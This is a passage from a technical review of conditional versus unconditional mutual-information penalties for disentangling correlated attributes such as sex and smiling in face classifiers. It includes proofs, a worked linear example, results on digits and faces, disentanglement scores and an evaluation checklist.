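The shortest proof uses the data-processing inequality. If b is calculated from a alone, then I(b; y) ≤ I(a; y) for any y, so processing a variable cannot add information about anything else. For example, a blurred copy of a photograph can't contain more information about the weather that day than the original does.

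Now suppose that both subspaces determined their attributes completely. One could then calculate s1 from z1 and s2 from z2, and applying the inequality to each side in turn would give

I(s1; s2) ≤ I(z1; s2) ≤ I(z1; z2).

If the subspaces share no information, the right-hand side is zero, so the attributes can't share any either, which contradicts the assumption that they do.

Funke and colleagues give a longer proof of the proposition. It uses interaction information, which extends MI to three or more variables and can be negative. They assume that both subspaces are perfect and show that the interaction information among the two attributes and the two subspaces would then have to be both positive and no greater than zero.

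The data-processing inequality also gives a minimum for how much information the subspaces must share. At correlation 0.8, the labels "male" and "smiling" share 0.53 bits, so two subspaces that determine them perfectly must share at least that much. An MI penalty penalizes all of this shared information. Hu and Chen take it as established that enforcing independence between the representations of correlated attributes loses attribute information.

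The loss of accuracy follows from simple arithmetic that is not in the paper. Predictions made from independent subspaces are independent. If they are also balanced, with half of the faces predicted to be male and half predicted to be smiling, the two predictions disagree on 50% of the faces. The true labels disagree on only 10%, so on at least 40% of the faces the predictions disagree where the labels agree, and one of the two predictions must be wrong.

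That is at least 40 errors per 100 faces. With two predictions per face, the mean error is at least 20%, so **mean accuracy cannot exceed 80%**. By the same argument, balanced attributes with a positive correlation c have a minimum mean error of c/4, which is 10% when c is 0.4 and 5% when c is 0.2.

A model could reach the limit of 80% in several ways. For example, it could predict sex perfectly and get smiling right on 60% of the faces, or it could get both right on 80%. In each case all the errors would fall on the common combinations, smiling men and unsmiling women, because the model has to predict the uncommon combinations more often than they occur in the data. The supervised baseline has the opposite fault.

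The bound depends only slightly on the predictions being balanced. A model that called about two-thirds of the faces male and two-thirds smiling could reach a mean accuracy of 83% with independent predictions. Proposition 3.1 is of little use for noisy data, because no subspace can determine its attribute completely if the image does not. The arithmetic behind the bound, however, applies to any independent predictions, however noisy the images are. It limits accuracy as long as the training correlation holds, but on uncorrelated data, independent predictions can be perfectly accurate.

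### Penalties that stop short of independence

Both the proposition and the bound assume that the MI between the subspaces is exactly zero. In practice, the MI term in the training objective usually has a weight, λ. With a small λ, training may produce subspaces that still share a good deal of information and predict well, which Proposition 3.1 does not rule out. In their toy classification task, Funke and colleagues weighted the independence term 100 times as heavily as the classification loss, so that experiment came close to the case the proposition covers.

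Estimation errors can also leave some dependence between the subspaces. Chen and colleagues report that the discriminator method tends to underestimate total correlation. Funke and colleagues note that some other methods minimise a lower bound on the MI, which does not guarantee that the MI itself falls. The subspaces of a model trained with an MI penalty may therefore be less independent than the objective suggests, and the model may be more accurate as a result.

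A weaker penalty still cannot distinguish the dependence that should stay from the dependence that should go. Suppose the two subspaces share 0.7 bits, of which 0.53 come from the correlation between the attributes and the rest from traces of a beard in the subspace for smiling. Training could lower the total to 0.53 bits by removing these traces, but it could equally do so by keeping them and describing the smile less accurately. The prediction losses do not ensure the first outcome, because the beard also helps to predict smiling in the training data. Tuning λ can find a tolerable compromise between keeping traces of the beard and losing information about the smile, but choosing λ well requires test data in which the correlation has changed.

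## Why conditioning on the attributes works in a linear problem

Unlike an MI penalty, a CMI penalty can distinguish the correlation between the attributes from traces of one attribute in the wrong subspace. Funke and colleagues justify this with a linear problem that can be solved exactly, without training a network or estimating mutual information. They compare the best predictions with the MI between the subspaces set to exactly zero, with the CMI set to exactly zero, and with neither constraint. The CMI penalty does what they claim in the example they calculate, but the result is less general than they state.

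### The causal graph

With a common cause behind both attributes, and each subspace determined only by its own attribute and independent noise, the causal graph is a single chain:

z1 ← s1 ← common cause → s2 → z2.

Take foot length as s1 and body height as s2, with age as the common cause. If z1 indicates a long foot, the person is probably an adult, so z2 probably indicates a tall body. But if we already know the true foot length, z1 tells us nothing more about age, and therefore nothing more about height or z2. Knowing the true height cuts the chain at the other end. Observing either attribute therefore blocks the path between the subspaces, which gives two constraints:

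I(z1; z2 | s1) = 0 and I(z1; z2 | s2) = 0.

This argument doesn't need a common cause. It depends on every path between the subspaces running through both attributes. If s1 affected s2 directly, the path would be z1 ← s1 → s2 → z2, and observing either attribute would still block it.

The graph describes the representation the designer wants, but an encoder may not produce it. The encoder computes both subspaces from the same input, so z1 can pick up traces of s2, and both subspaces can pick up the same noise. The constraints follow from the graph, but we cannot tell from the graph alone whether an encoder that satisfies them must also have separated the attributes.

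### The linear problem

The inputs come from

x = As + n,

where s = (s1, s2) is a pair of normally distributed attributes, A is a matrix that mixes them into two readings, and n is normally distributed noise. Let each attribute have mean 0 and variance 1, let c be their correlation in training, and let the noise in each reading be independent with variance v. In the worked example A is the identity matrix I, so each reading is one attribute plus noise:

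x1 = s1 + n1, x2 = s2 + n2.

For example, x1 could be a rough measurement of foot length and x2 a rough measurement of height. The training correlation is 0.8 and v is 0.1.

The encoder is a matrix W, each subspace is a single number, and each readout multiplies that number by a constant. Since the attributes play identical roles, the solutions have a symmetric form:

ŝ1 = a·x1 + b·x2, ŝ2 = b·x1 + a·x2.

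Here b measures how much the prediction of one attribute depends on the reading of the other. On data with correlation c′, the mean squared error of each prediction is

(1 − a)² + b² + v(a² + b²) − 2(1 − a)·b·c′.

The variance explained is 1 minus this error, because the attributes have variance 1. Only the last term contains c′, so a correlation shift doesn't change the error if b = 0 or a = 1.

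Funke and colleagues report the variance explained at correlations of 0.8 and 0. The results for −0.8, the error formula and the step-by-step derivations below are not in their paper.

### The supervised baseline

The best predictions are easiest to derive from the sum and difference of the attributes, which are uncorrelated. The sum s1 + s2 has variance 2(1 + c) = 3.6, and the noise in x1 + x2 has variance 0.2. The best estimate of the sum is x1 + x2 times the fraction of its variance that is not noise, 3.6/3.8, or about 0.95. The difference s1 − s2 has a variance of only 0.4, with the same noise variance, so its best estimate is x1 − x2 times 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Because big differences between the attributes are rare in training, the model shrinks any measured difference by a third to account for noise.

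The prediction of s1 is half the sum of the two estimates, with a ≈ 0.81 and b ≈ 0.14. Someone with a foot reading of 1 and a height reading of 1 gets a predicted foot length of 0.95. If the height reading is −1 instead, the prediction falls to 0.67.

The baseline explains 91.9% of the variance in training, 87.6% on uncorrelated data and 83.3% at a correlation of −0.8. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.85, higher than the attributes' 0.8. Even on uncorrelated data, the predictions have a correlation of 0.34.

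The same steps give a general formula for the loss. With D = (1 + v)² − c², the solution is b = vc/D and 1 − a = v(1 + v)/D, so a fall in the correlation from c to 0 raises the error by

2v²(1 + v)c² / D².

At c = 0.8, this is 0.1 percentage points of variance explained for v = 0.01, 4.3 points for v = 0.1, a maximum of about 23 points near v = 1.3, and 9.7 points for v = 10. In the regression experiments of Funke and colleagues, the baseline also lost the most at intermediate noise.

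### The MI penalty

Normally distributed variables are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated, so an MI of zero only requires z1 and z2 to be uncorrelated. The sum and the difference of the readings already are. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives

u = (x1 + x2)/√3.8 and d = (x1 − x2)/√0.6,

which are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. This step is known as whitening. Rotating the pair (u, d) by any angle leaves it uncorrelated, and apart from changes of sign and scale, every uncorrelated pair of subspaces is such a rotation. What remains is to choose the angle that predicts the attributes best. Funke and colleagues give it as −π/4, or 45 degrees, which leads to

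z1 = (u + d)/√2, z2 = (u − d)/√2.

With the best readouts, a is about 1.07 and b is about −0.46, so the model now subtracts almost half of the height reading from the foot reading. It predicts a foot length of 0.61 for someone whose foot and height readings are both 1, and 1.53 if the height reading is −1 instead.

These predictions are poor because whitening gives the sum and the difference equal weight. The difference accounts for only 10% of each attribute's variance, and a third of the measured difference is noise, but it contributes half of each prediction's variance. The predictions explain 69.8% of the variance in training, 65.0% on uncorrelated data and 60.1% at a correlation of −0.8.

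No pair of exactly independent subspaces can do better here. The model loses information about the attributes, as expected from Proposition 3.1 for noiseless attributes. It is also not robust, because its predictions are uncorrelated only on data with the training correlation. When the attributes are uncorrelated, the predictions have a correlation of −0.73.

### The CMI penalty

Now let z1 = x1 and z2 = x2. Among people with the same foot length, x1 varies only because of its own measurement noise, which is independent of height and x2. The same holds for x2 among people of the same height, so this choice satisfies both conditional constraints.

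The best readout multiplies each reading by the share of its variance that is not noise, 1/(1 + v) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With b = 0, the last term of the error formula vanishes, so the readout explains 90.9% of the variance at every correlation. This readout also gives the best possible predictions for uncorrelated attributes, so ordinary regression on training data reweighted to remove the correlation would produce it too.

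| | Supervised baseline | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, correlation 0.8 (training) | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Variance explained, correlation 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| Variance explained, correlation −0.8 | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.9% |
| MI between subspaces in training | 0.95 bits | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| CMI between subspaces, given either attribute | 0.14 bits | 0.77 bits | 0 |

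The paper does not give the amounts in bits. They follow from a formula for normally distributed variables, I = −½ log2(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two variables (for the CMI, their correlation when the attribute is held fixed). The attributes share 0.74 bits. The baseline's subspaces share more because each uses both readings. With the CMI penalty, the subspaces share less than the attributes do because the noise hides part of the relationship.

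The last row shows that the MI penalty, which makes the subspaces independent over the whole training set, raises their CMI from 0.14 to 0.77 bits. By the conditional criterion, it leaves the attributes more mixed than no penalty does.

The robust CMI solution explains one percentage point less variance than the baseline as long as the training correlation holds. The baseline remains better until the correlation falls to about 0.61. Below that, the CMI solution is better, by 3.3 points at zero and 7.6 points at −0.8.

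### Discrepancies in the printed example

The noise variance of 0.01 that Funke and colleagues report does not reproduce their results if the attributes have variance 1. The baseline and the CMI solution would then both explain about 99%, and the shift to uncorrelated data would lower the baseline's figure by only 0.1 points. Their percentages, and the matrices they print for the baseline and the MI penalty, require a noise variance one tenth that of the attributes. A noise variance of 0.01 would be right if the attributes had a variance of 0.1, but they do not state the attributes' variance.

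The identity matrix they print for the CMI penalty is also slightly off. With it, the predictions would equal the readings and explain 90.0% of the variance, whereas the reported 90.9% requires readouts of 1/1.1. The encoder can still be the identity, as they say, because the readouts do the scaling.

One formula also mistakenly equates the expected squared error with the total variance of the attributes. The error is only the part of that variance the predictions don't explain. None of this changes the comparison between the three objectives.

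### Do the constraints force the attributes apart?

The argument so far shows that a separated representation satisfies the constraints. A training objective also requires the converse, because an encoder might satisfy the constraints without separating the attributes. Funke and colleagues say that conditional independence is sufficient for a robust representation and that the best solution under the constraints is W = A⁻¹, the inverse of the mixing matrix, but they give no proof. There is a short proof for the case A = I.

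Write the subspaces as

z1 = w11·x1 + w12·x2, z2 = w21·x1 + w22·x2.

Among people with the same s1, the reading x1 has variance v, from noise alone. The reading x2 has variance v + 1 − c², because s2 still varies by 1 − c² when s1 is fixed. The two readings are uncorrelated within this group. The constraint given s1 therefore says that

v·w11w21 + (v + 1 − c²)·w12w22 = 0,

and the constraint given s2 is the same with the variances exchanged:

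(v + 1 − c²)·w11w21 + v·w12w22 = 0.

Adding the equations gives w11w21 + w12w22 = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives w11w21 = w12w22, provided that c is not 1 or −1. Both products must therefore be zero, so neither reading can contribute to both subspaces.

Only three kinds of encoder meet this condition. In a diagonal encoder, each subspace uses its own reading. A swapped encoder gives each subspace the other attribute's reading. The remaining possibility is that one subspace is empty, in which case the other may use any mixture of the readings. The constraints alone cannot rule out the swapped and empty encoders, but the prediction loss can:

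| Encoder | z1 uses | z2 uses | Variance explained in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | x1 | x2 | 90.9% |
| Swapped | x2 | x1 | 58.2% |
| One subspace empty | nothing | x1 and x2 | at most 46.0% |

The diagonal encoder does better at any noise level and any correlation short of perfect. When the correlation is perfect, the two equations become identical, and no amount of data could show which attribute a subspace describes. The proof also works if each subspace has several dimensions, as long as the encoder is linear.

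Funke and colleagues already knew this solution for their toy classification task, so they set W = I instead of training an encoder with the CMI penalty. They then confirmed that a discriminator could do no better than chance on the resulting subspaces. This supports the claim that the constraints describe the goal correctly, but it doesn't show that training with a discriminator would reach that goal.

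### One constraint is not enough

It might seem wasteful to condition on both attributes, since observing either one blocks the path in the causal graph. But an encoder can satisfy a single constraint and still mix the attributes. With v = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the constraint given s1 is

0.1·w11w21 + 0.46·w12w22 = 0.

One solution is

z1 = x1 − 0.025·x2, z2 = x2 + 0.115·x1.

The trace of x1 in z2 contributes 0.0115 to the covariance, and the much smaller trace of x2 in z1 contributes −0.0115. This encoder explains 91.2% of the variance in training, slightly more than the diagonal one, so its prediction loss is lower. It explains 90.1% on uncorrelated data and 89.0% at a correlation of −0.8.

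Nearly all of the loss in variance explained is in s2, where it drops from 91.8% in training to 86.9% at a correlation of −0.8. For s1, it stays between 90.5% and 91.1%. Conditioning on s1 removes most of the variation in x1, so a trace of x1 in the wrong subspace has little effect on the covariance, and would have none without noise. Detecting traces of s1 in z2 requires the constraint conditioned on s2, and detecting traces of s2 in z1 requires the constraint conditioned on s1.

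### Where the linear result stops

The result does not hold for every way of mixing the attributes into the readings, at least when the noise is independent between readings and has the same variance in each, as Funke and colleagues assume. One could wrongly infer from the formula W = A⁻¹ that it always holds.

Applying the inverse to the input gives

A⁻¹x = s + A⁻¹n.

Each subspace then contains its own attribute plus some noise, so the attributes are perfectly separated. But A⁻¹ also transforms the noise, whose covariance matrix becomes v(AᵀA)⁻¹. If this matrix has nonzero entries off the diagonal, z1 and z2 share noise. The causal graph then has an additional path between them that does not run through either attribute, so conditioning on the attributes cannot block it. The path is absent only if the columns of A are orthogonal. Each column is the pattern that one attribute leaves in the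 readings, so orthogonal columns mean that the patterns do not overlap.

For a case with overlap, take

A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]],

so that x1 = s1 + 0.5·s2 + n1 and x2 = s2 + n2. The instrument for foot length now also responds to height. The columns, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), are not orthogonal. The inverse subtracts half of x2 from x1, which gives

z1 = s1 + n1 − 0.5·n2, z2 = s2 + n2.

Both subspaces contain n2, and their noise has a covariance of −0.5v, or −0.05. The CMI is 0.03 bits given s1 and 0.04 bits given s2. These amounts are small, but an encoder that meets the constraints exactly must remove them.

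It can do so by mixing the attributes a little. Solving both constraints for this A shows that, apart from swapped and empty encoders, the only solution has subspaces proportional to

s1 + 0.086·s2 + noise and s2 + 0.086·s1 + noise.

Among people with the same s1, the trace of s2 in z1 creates a covariance of +0.031, which cancels the covariance of −0.031 from the noise. The penalty has thus put a trace of the wrong attribute into each subspace in order to hide the shared noise. The effect on the predictions is moderate:

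| Variance explained for the mixed readings | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.5% |
| Both CMI constraints satisfied | 91.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| True inverse with best readouts | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The constraints still prevent most of the damage. When the correlation falls to zero, the baseline loses 8.0 points and the constrained solution loses 1.7. The trace of the wrong attribute also shrinks as the noise decreases, from 0.086 to about 0.013 at v = 0.01. However, correlation shifts do little harm to the baseline at such low noise levels, so the constraints are most useful at higher noise levels, where they are also least exact.

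Hu and Chen therefore overstate the 2022 paper's result when they credit it with a proof for linear regression. The numerical example is sound because it uses A = I, and the uniqueness proof also holds for any A with orthogonal columns. For other mixing matrices with this kind of noise, satisfying the constraints and inverting A are different goals. Photographs are unlikely to meet the orthogonality condition exactly, since a beard and a smile both change the pixels around the mouth, and a shadow there makes both harder to detect. Support for using the CMI penalty on images therefore has to come from experiments.

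### Constant error without separation

Funke and colleagues propose measuring disentanglement in correlated data by how well a model predicts under correlation shift. They reason that a model which predicts one attribute badly for certain values of another has not separated the two. This reasoning is sound, but a model can also mix the attributes and still perform equally well at every correlation.

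The error formula gives an example. Its last term, −2(1 − a)·b·c′, is zero if b = 0, but also if a = 1. So consider the predictions

ŝ1 = x1 + b·x2, ŝ2 = b·x1 + x2,

which correspond to the matrix [[1, b], [b, 1]]. Their error is b² + v(1 + b²) whatever the correlation. With b = 0.2 and v = 0.1, they explain 85.6% of the variance at 0.8, at 0 and at −0.8. Yet a person who is one standard deviation taller, with feet of the same length, gets a predicted foot length that is 0.2 higher. The supervised baseline, which does fail under correlation shift, mixes the attributes less, with b = 0.14.

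The baseline fails because it multiplies each attribute's own reading by a factor a below 1, which pulls predictions towards the average. For someone with long feet, the contribution from height offsets part of this pull if they are tall, but lowers the predicted foot length further if they are short. With a = 1, there is no pull towards the average, so the contribution from height adds the same squared error to common and rare combinations of attributes.

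None of the three objectives would produce this matrix, because when b is positive and the correlation is 0.8, reducing a while keeping b fixed always lowers the training error. A model trained in some other way could still come close to it, so a constant score needs a further check. One check is to compare the score with that of a model trained on uncorrelated data, which here would explain 90.9%. The score of 85.6% is lower, but a weak encoder could also lower it. The CMI on the training data is a more specific check. It is 0.19 bits for these predictions, even higher than the baseline's 0.14.

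The most direct check is to hold one attribute fixed and vary the other. Among people with the same true foot length, the average predicted foot length should not change with height. It rises by 0.2 per standard deviation of height in the constructed example and by 0.14 for the baseline, but does not rise for the CMI solution.

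## Checking a trained model: results on digits and faces

The linear problem shows the benefit of the conditional constraints when an encoder meets them exactly. An encoder trained against a discriminator meets them only approximately, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the benefit remains. Funke and colleagues compared the three objectives on an artificial classification task, on pairs of partly covered digits and on faces.

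### The toy classification task

The artificial task is the toy problem of +1 and −1 attributes with noisy readings, in versions with two, four and ten attributes. Every pair of attributes has the same correlation, which Funke and colleagues set to 0, 0.6 or 0.95 in training. With four and ten attributes they tested only positive correlations, because a correlation shared by every pair among K attributes cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1), which is −1/3 for four attributes and −1/9 for ten.

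Funke and colleagues inserted the CMI solution by hand in this task instead of having an encoder learn it. With a noise variance of 1, its accuracy is 84% for every attribute, however many there are, like that of the classifier that ignored s2 in the worked example.

The other two models were trained, and training with the MI penalty was sensitive to the learning rate. The best rate changed with the noise, the correlation and the number of attributes, so Funke and colleagues chose among five values. The task therefore compares two trained models with an ideal one. It confirms that the separated solution stays robust with more than two attributes, but it doesn't show whether training with the CMI penalty would find that solution or be less sensitive to the learning rate. Those questions remain open until the experiments on digits and faces.

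### Pairs of partly covered digits

The second task uses MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each image shows two digits side by side, and the classifier has to name both the left digit and the right digit, which are the two attributes. Funke and colleagues used only 3s and 8s, which are hard to tell apart when partly covered. At a training correlation of 0.9, the two digits match in 95% of the images, so a classifier can guess a badly covered digit from its neighbour.

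A program generated the images during training, in four steps:

1. It drew a combination (3-3, 3-8, 8-3 or 8-8) with the frequencies that the chosen correlation requires.
2. It picked a random image of each digit.
3. It covered parts of each digit separately with irregular grey patches.
4. It joined the two into a picture 32 pixels high and 64 wide.

The patches had to be grey because a black one would be invisible against MNIST's black background, and a partly covered 8 could then look exactly like a clean 3. Patch size controlled the noise level. The encoder was a three-layer network with 50 units per layer, and it produced ten numbers, five for each digit.

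Funke and colleagues trained at correlations of 0, 0.6 and 0.9 and tested at correlations from −1 (the digits never match) to 1 (they always match). They present the results as curves without a table, so the ranking of the methods is more certain than the size of the differences between them. The baseline and the MI penalty both fail when the correlation shifts. Funke and colleagues call the CMI penalty "more robust", which is a weaker claim than saying its accuracy stays constant.

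The MI penalty was bound to perform poorly on the training mixture too. If the subspaces were exactly independent, its mean error at a correlation of 0.9 would be at least 22.5% even without patches, by the c/4 rule for independent, balanced predictions.

Both attributes in this design are digits, so a model can't be relying on one merely because its type is easier to learn. With coloured digits, a popular alternative, a model might rely on colour for that reason, since colour is easier to learn than shape.

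However, the digit task also suits the CMI penalty better than a fixed set of photographs does, for two reasons. First, each digit has its own half of the image and its own patches, so the pixels that show one attribute contain neither the other attribute nor its noise. This resembles the orthogonal columns that made the linear result exact. Second, the program could keep producing new 3-8 pairs throughout training, although they stayed infrequent.

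### Errors on faces

Funke and colleagues added no noise to the faces, but they had to create the correlation between "male" and "smiling". *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that the two are only weakly correlated in CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the same portraits. The training set at a correlation of 0.8 contained 10,260 images, which comes to 4,617 smiling men and as many unsmiling women, but only 513 each of smiling women and unsmiling men.

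After training on this set, the three models made the following errors on validation faces with the same correlation:

| | Supervised baseline | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Man, smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Woman, smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Man, not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The CMI penalty halves the baseline's error on unsmiling men and lowers the error on smiling women from 33% to 19%, but it roughly doubles the error on the common combinations. The MI penalty produces high error rates on the common combinations, as expected when predictions are nearly independent.

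Funke and colleagues also tested the same models on natural data, faces they had not selected for any particular correlation. In the order of the table, the error rates were 4%, 4%, 29% and 51% for the baseline; 23%, 28%, 12% and 31% for the MI penalty; and 10%, 9%, 20% and 29% for the CMI penalty. No rate differed from the one in the table by more than five points, as one would hope when only the correlation changes. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so these differences also give a rough idea of how far to trust the individual figures.

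Weighting the validation rates by the share of each combination gives the overall error at any test correlation. The paper does not include this calculation:

| Correlation in the test data | Supervised baseline | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| −0.8 | 37% | 19% | 21% |

From the first row to the last, the baseline's error rises by 29 points and the CMI-penalised model's by 10, so the penalty removes almost two-thirds of the increase. Funke and colleagues write that minimising CMI can "largely eliminate the gap", but this overstates the result for these faces, because the penalised model's error still doubles under the correlation shift, which is a considerable gap. The baseline is also more accurate until the correlation falls to about 0.62, so someone who expects only a mild shift would be better off without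 the penalty.

The MI penalty does slightly better at −0.8, but Funke and colleagues warn against choosing it based on the anticorrelated faces alone, since the same model does poorly on data like its training data. Its errors fall mainly on smiling men and unsmiling women, who make up only 10% of the anticorrelated set. On uncorrelated faces, it is not meaningfully better than the baseline.

They repeated the comparison at training correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The CMI penalty helped most at medium and high correlations and did no harm at low ones.

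### What counts as an error

The paper does not define the errors in its table. The caption lists incorrect predictions per subgroup, which could mean mistakes about a single attribute or faces for which the model mispredicts at least one of the two attributes.

The second reading is more likely. In the accuracy curves for the same faces, the axis marks run from 75% to 95%, but an error of 37% would put the baseline's accuracy on anticorrelated data at 63%, well below that range. The table and the curves are consistent if the table scores each pair of attributes together and the curves average over the attributes. A face given the right sex but the wrong expression would then count as a full error in the table and half an error in the curves.

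The model trained with the MI penalty had an error of 25% at a correlation of 0.8. The table probably counts a face as an error if either attribute is wrong. In that case, exactly independent predictions would give an error of at least about a third, even if the model could choose how many faces to call male or smiling. So training probably stopped short of independence, and the model was more accurate than it would have been if the penalty had fully succeeded. If the table instead averages over single attributes, 25% is compatible with exact independence.

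### Why the gap does not close

Some of the remaining error may be unrelated to the correlation. The training set contained nine times as many smiling men as unsmiling men, so the encoder had fewer examples of unsmiling men to learn from. Unsmiling men also had a higher error than smiling women under all three objectives, although the training set contained the same number of each, so unsmiling men are probably inherently harder to classify. Funke and colleagues trained a model at correlation 0, but their tables do not give its errors for each combination, so we can't tell how much of the 25% would remain without any correlation in training.

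Wrong labels add slightly to the measured error. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports that the "smiling" label differs in 7.7% of duplicate face pairs, compared with 0.5% for "male". If the mistakes are independent, about 4% of the "smiling" labels are wrong, so a classifier that judged every smile correctly would still appear to make some errors in each group. Wrong labels cannot explain why the classifier does so much worse on the rare combinations, because selecting images by label does not change the label error rate within each combination.

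The rest could come from the penalty itself, because the conditional constraints need not separate overlapping attributes exactly and the discriminator may miss some dependence. The learning rates may also have contributed. Funke and colleagues picked them by accuracy on validation data that had the same correlation as the training data, which favours models that use that correlation. Choosing them differently might have given a more robust model with the same penalty.

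### Disentanglement scores

Most research on disentanglement reports summary scores instead of errors, and three such scores are especially common. A summary score compares the representation with the true attributes and gives one number, usually between 0 and 1.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen and colleagues. For each attribute, the gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest MI between that attribute and any dimension of the representation, divided by the attribute's entropy. The MIG is the average of these gaps over all attributes. A high MIG means that each attribute has one dimension that carries far more information about it than any other dimension does.

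Separated attribute predictability (SAP) uses the same kind of gap but measures predictability instead of MI. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes it, a simple classifier (a support vector machine) predicts each attribute from each dimension alone. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, the gap in accuracy is at most 0.5, because guessing is still right half the time when a dimension is useless.

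DCI disentanglement measures how close each dimension of a representation comes to being important for only one attribute. Roth and colleagues, who used it as their main measure, train a predictor for each attribute on the whole representation and record how important every dimension is to it. They then convert each dimension's importances into shares that add up to 1. The dimension's score is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, with the entropy scaled so that equal shares give a score of 0. If a dimension has a share of 0.9 for "smiling" and 0.1 for "male", its entropy is 0.47 bits and its score is 0.53. The overall score is an average of the dimensions' scores, weighted by their importance.

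*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) uses MIG and DCI together. MIG requires one dimension for each attribute, but of the two, only DCI detects when a dimension carries several attributes. The paper leaves out SAP because SAP agrees poorly with other scores.

Correlated test data distort these scores. Suppose z1 is exactly the label "male" and z2 is exactly the label "smiling", so the representation is perfect. If the two labels have a correlation of 0.8 in the test faces, z1 carries one bit about "male", but z2 also carries 0.53 bits about it, so the MIG is only 0.47. On uncorrelated faces, the same representation has a MIG of 1. The correlation also lowers SAP from 0.5 to 0.1, because the "smiling" label predicts a person's sex correctly 90% of the time.

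Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied such distortions systematically in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They used formulas, not trained models, to build representations from known factors, so any misleading result had to come from the score. When the factors were correlated, DCI was too low for representations that had separated them. The mean correlation coefficient, another common score, was too high, reaching 0.97 for representations that mixed the factors.

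Funke and colleagues avoided the problem by training on correlated faces and computing the scores on uncorrelated ones. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) follows the same procedure for the same reason. Some of the scores need exactly one number per attribute, so Funke and colleagues trained new models whose representation had two numbers instead of ten. The scores therefore do not describe the very models in the error table. The values are averages over five models, with 68% confidence intervals:

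| Score on uncorrelated faces | Supervised baseline | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.506 ± 0.010 | 0.455 ± 0.074 | 0.674 ± 0.007 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.460 ± 0.009 | 0.596 ± 0.038 | 0.807 ± 0.023 |
| SAP | 0.306 ± 0.003 | 0.296 ± 0.046 | 0.389 ± 0.005 |
| Interventional robustness | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.548 ± 0.038 | 0.531 ± 0.041 |

The CMI penalty leads clearly on the first three scores. Its SAP of 0.389 is better than it looks because the maximum is 0.5. The MI penalty leads only on the interventional robustness score, which measures how little a dimension changes when attributes other than its own do, and the intervals overlap too widely for that lead to be meaningful. Even the solution that Funke and colleagues inserted by hand in the toy task reached only 0.605 on this score with ten attributes, so the score is a poor guide when the data are noisy.

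Two older scores, named after β-VAE and FactorVAE, were at or very near 1 for all three objectives, including the baseline, so they are no use for detecting this fault.

Funke and colleagues also directly measured the dependence between the two numbers, using a version of total correlation for normally distributed variables. It was 0.222 for the baseline and 0.011 for the CMI penalty. If these are in natural-logarithm units, as is usual, they correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.15. The baseline's two subspaces remained strongly related on faces where sex and smiling were unrelated. The CMI penalty removed most of that dependence, which suggests that leftover traces of the wrong attribute are not the main source of its remaining errors, although this evidence is tentative because the representation was smaller.

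Disentanglement scores can't replace error rates. In the toy task with ten attributes, training with the MI penalty gave a DCI score of 0.980, close to the hand-set solution's 0.998. But these scores were computed on uncorrelated data, so they can't show how much accuracy the MI penalty loses on correlated data. Joshi and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a representation that had lost nine of ten factors got a perfect DCI disentanglement score.

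Träuble and colleagues recalculated several scores for their two correlated factors alone, to avoid averaging over many factors. DCI then tracked how mixed those two factors were, while the other scores showed weak trends or none.

### How far the face result reaches

The encoders were simple networks, even by the standards of 2022. A stronger encoder would recognise smiles more reliably and so benefit less from using the correlation. The baseline's fault and the benefit of the CMI penalty would probably both be smaller. The experiments don't show how much of either would remain in a large pretrained model.

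The experiments on photographs used only one pair of attributes, both with fairly reliable labels, and the correlation between them was artificial. In ordinary datasets, the attributes may be harder to label, and whatever causes the correlation may change the images themselves as well as how often each combination of attributes appears.

The comparison includes only two alternatives, the supervised baseline and the MI penalty, and neither uses the labels to identify rare combinations. The CMI penalty uses the labels to form its groups, so part of its advantage may come from information that any method could use, for example by giving rare combinations more weight. The face experiment shows that conditioning works better than requiring full independence, but not that it is the best use of the labels.

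### A checklist for a trained model

The following checks apply to any classifier with one subspace per attribute, whichever objective produced it.

1. **Define an error first.** Count mistakes on each attribute separately as well as wrong pairs. For unsmiling men, this tells the tester whether the model misjudges the expression or the sex.
2. **Measure every combination.** Record its error and its number of examples, then calculate the overall error at the training correlation, at zero and at the reverse. A steady overall error is not enough, because the MI penalty had one and still failed on about a quarter of the common faces.
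3. **Train a control on uncorrelated data.** Its error for each combination is the level to aim for. The control can also expose a model with a constant error that still mixes the attributes, as in the constructed linear example.
4. **Test the subspaces for dependence.** Use data in which the attributes are independent, and let a newly trained discriminator look for dependence within each group. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) supports the first of these tests. In an experiment with smiling and gender in CelebA, the relative loss of accuracy under a shift correlated at 0.86 with the dependence between features.
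5. **Compute disentanglement scores on uncorrelated data.** Report MIG and DCI together, for the correlated pair alone, and next to the accuracy.
6. **Choose the settings without rewarding the correlation.** Average the errors of the four combinations with equal weight and pick the learning rate and penalty weight that minimise this average. A correlated validation set is sufficient if it contains enough rare examples. Keep separate data for the final test, and repeat the training from several random starting points.

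## When attribute labels are scarce, continuous or missing

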